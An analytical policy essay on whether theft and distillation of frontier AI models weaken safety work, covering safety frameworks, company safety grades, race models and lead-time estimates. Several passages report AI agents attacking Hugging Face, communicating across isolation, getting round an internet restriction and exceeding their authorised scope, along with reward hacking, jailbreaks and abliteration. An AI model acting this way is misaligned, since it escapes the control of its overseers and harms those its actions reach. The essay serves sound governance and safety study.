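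China also has its own framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first issued in July 2025 and followed with a second version a year later. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger precautions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a network launched in February 2025 is China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

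Z.ai, which the US agencies accuse of distillation, helped to write the most relevant document. The framework by Tse and colleagues, from November 2026, has three contributors from Z.ai and five from Concordia. It adapts the red and yellow lines to models that anyone can download, and sorts them into zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody strips the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
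- In the yellow zone, the developer should release in stages or only to vetted users.
- In the red zone, it should suspend or postpone the release.

Two of its rules would bind a company like Z.ai quite tightly. The developer should judge a model by the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could make of it after release. It should also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because it cannot monitor or withdraw the open one later. These rules are sensible, and an American company would find little to object to in them. But they are recommendations to developers in general, and do not specify who at Z.ai would stop a launch.

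### What they have done

There is patchier evidence of what developers have done than of what they have promised, but it does show that published Western research gets used. For the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek tested the model on public safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and a set of hostile prompts released by Anthropic. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o's, and better with an added filter. It also admitted that jailbreaks worked on the model and that better reasoning made the resulting answers more dangerous. CAISI's jailbreak test of a later version of R1 that month supported this admission more than the overall rating.

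Another outside tester in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, rated 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter that Concordia publishes, CAICT found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. CAICT has less reason than an American agency to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models. AI Safety in China also reports that CAICT expanded its benchmark in February 2026 to cover frontier risks.

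Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the best example of a company acting on a published idea at some disadvantage to itself. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues cite this release as an example, but they rely on Z.ai's own statement and do not say which zone the model fell into. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from K3.1 Pro is a second example, and the evidence for it also comes mostly from the company.

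Other news is harder to interpret. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reports that the department will rank alongside ByteDance's main product divisions, but the work it lists is finding, generating and cleaning training data. A company must do this before it can filter the data, though it is mostly what a developer would do to get a better model.

### The grades

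The best-known attempt to compare companies' safety is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. The table shows the overall grade and three of the six domains.

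| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did far better on current harms than on risk assessment. The current harms domain mostly measures how models behave on public safety benchmarks, along with the company's record on matters such as privacy and military use. The two companies scored one step below OpenAI and well ahead of Meta in that domain. Risk assessment covers whether the company tests for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check, and both companies failed it. This is roughly what one would expect if published research helps a copier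 train a better-behaved model but does not lead it to test for dangerous abilities.

Disclosure may account for some of the difference. The panel could grade only the information it had, so a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing could also have failed. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the Institute's survey. The Institute gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation to reduce the bias, but they still concluded that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected that regulation, not independent leadership on safety. None of the three had published a full safety framework. The evidence also predates GLM-5.3 and the framework that Z.ai helped to write.

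The results at the bottom of the table are hard to blame on copying. Mistral came last and xAI failed, but the US agencies accuse neither in their distillation advisory. At the top, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, according to the Institute. A copier that adopts one of their current policies in good faith will therefore get a weaker one than it would have two years ago.

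### Methods that also sell

One objection to the reply is that publishing safety methods also spreads capability. Learning from human feedback is the standard example. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The method made the models more truthful and less toxic, but it also turned an erratic text generator into a product people would pay for.

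The objection is sound, but it also explains which research copiers take up. They readily adopt methods that improve the product. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October on how DeepSeek reduces "reward hacking", in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. Reward hacking is a safety problem, but it also annoys customers who want working code. In May the newsletter reported that Concordia's monitoring of frontier models showed misuse safeguards improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Misuse safeguards protect a company from regulators and scandal, whereas few customers would notice whether a model resists shutdown.

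Some researchers claim that safety conflicts with performance less than companies fear. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports defences that improve safety "without compromising core capabilities". If that holds outside the laboratory, a copier loses its main excuse for ignoring them. One of the defences sets attacking and defending AI systems against each other to find and patch software flaws, but a system that is good at finding flaws can also help an attacker.

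### What secrecy costs

Measures against theft can shrink the public stock of safety research. Developers hide their models' reasoning partly to make the models harder to distill, but this also keeps the reasoning from outside researchers who study deception. When OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage, but also its wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look presentable. As a compromise, Tse and colleagues propose that developers state whether their safety monitors inspect the whole chain of reasoning or only the final answer.

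The Frontier Model Forum was founded in 2023 to advance safety research and good practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also use it to share information about those who distill their models, according to *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an openly partisan article from Fudan University in Shanghai. A forum can do both jobs, and nobody has measured whether the information sharing has crowded out the safety work, or whether fear of theft has led companies to publish less safety research.

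Fudan's article also predicts that American measures against distillation will cause a sudden rise in "alignment costs" late in training. Chinese developers often use "alignment" for all the work of making a model helpful and well behaved, so the prediction is partly about quality. It still suggests, perhaps unintentionally, that some of them get part of their models' good behaviour from American models' answers, and would have to do that work themselves if those answers were blocked.

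### Thieves with no reason to read it

The argument that published safety research closes the gap assumes that the copier wants a safe model. A criminal group that stole weights to write malware would have no use for a paper on training refusals, except as a guide to removing them. Abliteration, a technique for removing a model's refusals, grew out of published research into how models refuse. Some of the safety literature therefore helps such a group, and the rest has no effect on what it does.

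Only precautions the originator takes before the theft can limit such a thief, above all filtering the training data and guarding the weights. Published research still helps, because one originator can learn from another how to filter. The US and Chinese governments have at least discussed this kind of thief. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that on the sidelines of the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol on "best practices" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Chinese developers that publish their best weights would have to do more than improve their security, since a criminal can download those models.

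### Giving safety tools to rivals

Originators could also share some of what they now keep private. Sharing has support in both the United States and China. AI Safety in China reports that the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs a standards group, wants countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. The World Internet Conference report asks for shared evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies. German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* notes that both countries face cyberattacks, biological threats and the loss of human control over critical decisions.

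In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, advises keeping any dialogue narrow and pressing hard on export controls, because he thinks Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. The weak record of the Seoul signatories gives his view some support, though companies, not the Chinese government, made those promises. Direct contact between the American and Chinese governments on AI safety also froze for two years after their previous dialogue, in May 2024, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

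The closer a safety tool is to a dangerous capability, the harder it is to share, as with the codes that lock nuclear weapons, because sharing it depends more on the recipient's good faith. An American company can publish a test of whether a model allows its own shutdown without asking for anything in return. The worst a rival can do is train its model to pass that one test, which would make the score meaningless but the model no more capable. A hacking test is riskier to share because its problems have checkable answers, which developers need for reinforcement learning, so a rival could use it to train a model to hack. A detailed list of the biology to filter out would also show a hostile reader what to look up.

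Accounts of accidents may be the best thing to share, because a developer that copies another's methods skips the smaller failures the originator learned from. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR published its findings on how supposedly isolated agents had been communicating. A Chinese developer planning a similar test could use that report to check its own isolation without gaining any hacking skill.

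## How theft shortens the lead that could pay for safety work

The fourth premise is that theft takes away time the original developer would have spent on safety. Whether this is true depends on how much time a leading developer has to spare and how it uses that time.

### What a lead pays for

Suppose one developer reaches a certain level of ability in January and its nearest rival reaches it in May. The leader could stop improving its models for four months before the rival caught up. Or it could move enough staff and chips to safety work to slow its progress by a quarter. It would then lose a quarter of a month of its lead every month, so the lead would last sixteen months.

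Some safety work barely shortens a developer's lead. Researchers can study deception while their colleagues train the next model, and the only delay comes from the chips the research uses. A developer loses more of its lead when it has to finish one step before starting the next, as when it holds back a model that failed a test and trains it again.

A lead also gives time to people outside the company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones as preparation time for defenders, who can use the closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. An October 2026 experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows why they need that time. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases,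 for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders benefit from a lead even if the company uses all of it to increase sales. They would lose this head start if stolen weights reached criminals, but if a foreign intelligence service kept the weights to itself, they would lose it only against that service's hackers.

### A race where caution costs speed

Most research on how a shorter lead changes behaviour uses game theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

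In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing to a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's precautions depend on its margin over the second team, Δ:

1. The leader takes precaution s. To beat it, the second team has to make up the margin by being less careful, so its own precaution must be just under s − Δ.
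2. If the second team does this, it wins, and its AI is safe with a probability of about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s.
4. It therefore has no reason to compete as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e, its margin divided by the enmity between the teams, and still win. If the margin is 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, the leader takes 0.75 of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If a theft cuts the margin to 0.2, the leader takes only 0.25 of full precautions, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. This formula expresses the fourth premise, and all the danger in it comes from the originator's own AI.

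The premise fails when teams know only their own capability. With two teams, a team of capability x then chooses precaution x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, whatever its rival does. A leader that never discovers a theft takes the same precautions as before. The thief now has a higher x, so it takes more precautions, because a strong team expects to win without skimping on them. A secret theft therefore doesn't raise the risk in this version of the model, though Armstrong and colleagues did not study theft.

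Spies also report how far a rival has got, and that information can change the risk even if they steal no technology. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Capability matters a lot (μ = 2), enmity 1 | Capability matters a lot (μ = 2), enmity 0.5 | Capability matters little (μ = 0.5), enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 0% | 0% | 50% |
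| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Spying that exposes both sides' progress moves the race from the table's middle row to the bottom one, which makes a disaster more likely in the first two columns and less likely in the last. Theft could also bring in a competitor that would otherwise stay out. When every team knows the others' capabilities and μ equals e, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

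The race in this model happens once, and only the winner's AI can do harm. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, and several companies' systems are in use at the same time.

### When a lead doesn't guarantee victory

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their race between two states, each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its precautions, and its chance of winning is

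exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small advantage affects the chance of winning. A state that is 0.3 ahead wins about 65% of the time if m is 2, and almost always if m is 20. Disasters generally become more likely as m rises, because cutting corners is tempting only when it greatly improves the chance of winning.

Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's progress. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close drop precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, private information becomes safer when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6, the level at which a state 0.3 ahead would win about 86% of the time.

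They treat a world in which espionage makes secrets impossible to keep as one with public information, so on their account spying can calm a race. Their example is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. An accurate report from a spy might have slowed the Americans down. But information can also speed up a race, as it did when the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that a rival was slightly ahead. South Africa assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far it had got.

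Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the theft of technology to later research, but one of their extensions applies to stolen weights. In it, the loser can also run the dangerous technology, as a thief could, so both states' precautions affect the overall risk. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. If both states' precautions matter equally and each state thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered, at least in the version where neither knows its own capability.

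*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states use risky technology before learning to control it, finds that a moderately hostile state that lags behind will hold off unless it catches up with the leader. Theft could let it catch up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same line of research finds a wide gap more dangerous than a narrow one when the rivals are bitter enemies. In that case, a theft that narrows the gap could reduce the risk.

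In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race game, and those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's previous move. If companies behave like these players, a theft would make the thief less inclined to take unsafe options and the originator more inclined to, so total risk could rise or fall.

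### How long the leads are

Several groups have measured how far the best Chinese or open-weight models trail the best American ones.

| Measured by | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models on its general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models on the same index, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
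| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models at hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure depends on a test that is generous to open models. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores gives a similar lag of about seven months, since open models were 8 points behind and the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

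Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post comparing public and private benchmarks, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found a gap of only 2.7%. A difference in scores is hard to convert into time, since 2.7% could be several months' work if progress on that test is slow.

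AISI's comparison covers the leading closed models released up to February 2026. AISI cautions that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.2 was also 4 months behind the frontier on short tasks but nearly 7 months behind on long simulated attacks.

American developers are much closer to one another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index for about seven weeks, and that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for about a year before that, and no model since has led for much longer than three months.

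The time a model spends at the top of a ranking is only a rough measure of its company's lead. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) seems to have led for exactly seven weeks, from 5 March until 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) replaced it. Both models are OpenAI's, so the company's lead lasted longer than either model's. The difference between the two scores is smaller than the uncertainty in each, so the index may sometimes show a new leader when capability has barely changed. Public rankings also leave out models that companies are still testing privately.

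### Which rival sets the limit

A leader has to stay ahead of every serious rival, so the time it can use is the smaller of its lead over foreign rivals and its lead over domestic ones. In this table, 4 months stands for the foreign lead and 1.6 months for the domestic one. The 6 months is an invented figure for what the foreign lead might have been without copying.

| Situation | Foreign lead (months) | Domestic lead (months) | Usable time (months) |
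|---|---|---|---|
| Now, with past copying | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Now, if nobody had copied | 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A foreign rival steals the weights | Near 0 | 1.6 | Near 0 |
| Domestic companies agree to slow down | 4 | No longer a limit | 4 |
| They agree, and nobody had copied | 6 | No longer a limit | 6 |
| They agree, and a foreign rival steals the weights | Near 0 | No longer a limit | Near 0 |

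In the first two rows, copying takes no usable time from the leader, because an American competitor would have overtaken it first. Distillation would affect the usable time only if the accused companies came within about seven weeks of the frontier. As the companies compete now, the fourth premise is therefore weak for distillation and strong for stolen weights.

An agreement among American companies to stop racing one another would change this. Each month that copying cut from their lead over foreign developers would then be a month less for safety work. People who want American developers to slow down together therefore have more reason to worry about distillation than people who expect them to keep competing.

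Stolen training methods fall between the two. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovations would need perhaps three months for a new training run. A thief who got the methods on the day of release would therefore be at least three months behind, which is further behind than the nearest American rival. If the thief got them while the originator was still training, both could finish at about the same time.

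A company that depends on copying also has trouble overtaking the company it copies. Epoch AI says that replicating a leader's ideas and training on its outputs mainly help a company catch up, though catching up makes it easier to pull ahead later. If the US agencies are right that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development, the accused companies would run short of new material to copy soon after American developers paused to work on safety, so a pause would be less risky than the four-month figure suggests. If the agencies are wrong, those companies could overtake during a pause, but then theft is not the main reason the lead is short. Supporters of the theft argument can't easily claim both that China's progress depends on copying and that China would overtake America during a pause.

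Stealing weights is different, because a thief with a finished frontier model could develop it further without the originator, who may not know this has happened. Companies react to the lead they believe they have, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is reported to be able to keep out a determined state. A cautious executive might already assume that the company's lead over foreign rivals is shorter than the benchmarks show.

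### Whether companies spend their leads on safety

OpenAI used GPT-4's year as the leading model partly for safety work and partly to build its business, which gives a rough idea of what a developer does with a long lead. It said it had spent six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023. Its largest promise during the lead came that July, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to Jan Leike's team, which worked on controlling future AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that much. During the same year, OpenAI turned ChatGPT into a large business.

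Anthropic has since made the link between lead and caution part of its policy. According to Semafor, the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* similarly takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic's policy is the best evidence that a shorter lead can make a developer less careful, because the company announced in advance that it would act this way.

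The policy also gives Anthropic a reason to describe its rivals as close, because the company has promised to pause only when it is well ahead. It can use evidence of copying to explain why it isn't pausing. The policy took effect one day after Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of distilling Claude, though the timing may be a coincidence. If seven weeks doesn't count as a significant lead, competition from American companies would usually excuse Anthropic from pausing anyway.

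OpenAI's pauses in 2026 count against the idea that a developer needs a long lead before it will stop:

- After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.
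- In September an agent got round a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India.
- Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

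All three followed a visible failure, and OpenAI acted while American rivals were weeks behind or ahead. A two-week pause fits into a seven-week lead, so these cases can't show what the company would do if safety required a six-month pause. They also don't show that a longer lead would have prevented the failures. OpenAI might have used the extra time to test its agents more carefully or to train the next ones sooner.

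*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for gaining "an extra year or two". No company's own lead is long enough to provide that time. Even if every American developer joined in, their lead over foreign developers would provide about four to seven months of it. The rest would have to come from a much longer lead over China or from an agreement that included Chinese developers. On these figures, better security could protect the existing lead but couldn't provide the additional months needed.

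### Whether a narrower lead makes agreement easier

A narrower lead might do some good, because a leader that is sure of winning has little reason to accept limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when countries would find it in their own interest to stop developing superintelligent AI, notes that certainty about the outcome might encourage a front-runner to race. In the model, each country chooses between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

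A simplified calculation with that 15% illustrates the argument. Suppose, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, that winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0, that enmity is 0.8, and that a pause by both sides is worth 0.70 to each. The last three columns show each side's expected payoff from racing and what it would therefore prefer.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's value from racing | Rival's value from racing | Who prefers the pause |
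|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.20 | Only the rival |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.44 | Both |

The leader refuses to sign a pause agreement when its lead is long, but both sides would sign if the lead were short, so a theft that shortened the lead could make a pause possible.

They would also both be more tempted to cheat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, suppose that all teams promise full precautions and enmity is 0.8, meaning that a team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 0.2. A team 0.9 behind the leader in capability would have to drop almost all its precautions to win, leaving a 10% chance of a safe AI, so it does better by letting the leader win. A team 0.2 behind could win with an 80% chance of a safe AI, so it has a strong reason to break its promise. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a study of competing firms, finds something related. When the risk of disaster is high compared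 with profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the others will give up first.

Countries have agreed to limit weapons both when they were closely matched and when some were far behind. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of missiles. But most countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were far behind the nuclear powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries joined because a race would have been futile and the treaty offered them peaceful nuclear technology in return.

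The short record on AI doesn't favour the optimistic view. The American and Chinese governments held no direct talks on AI safety in 2025, though SCSP rated their countries' best models almost level that January. American companies are even closer to one another. After Amodei's essay, Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to put outside evaluators inside the company, according to the Indian news agency ANI. But outside evaluators don't by themselves slow anyone down, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The summer's accidents also explain the timing of Amodei's call better than the size of anyone's lead does.

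Theft is a particularly bad way to narrow a lead if the aim is an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology can build trust and so reduce enmity, whereas stealing it is likely to increase enmity. If a theft cut the leader's margin from 0.6 to 0.2 and raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader's precautions would fall from 0.75 to 0.2, a larger drop than the shorter lead alone would cause. Theft would also make an agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs, but a country that had agreed to pause could copy a rival's finished model without doing a training run.
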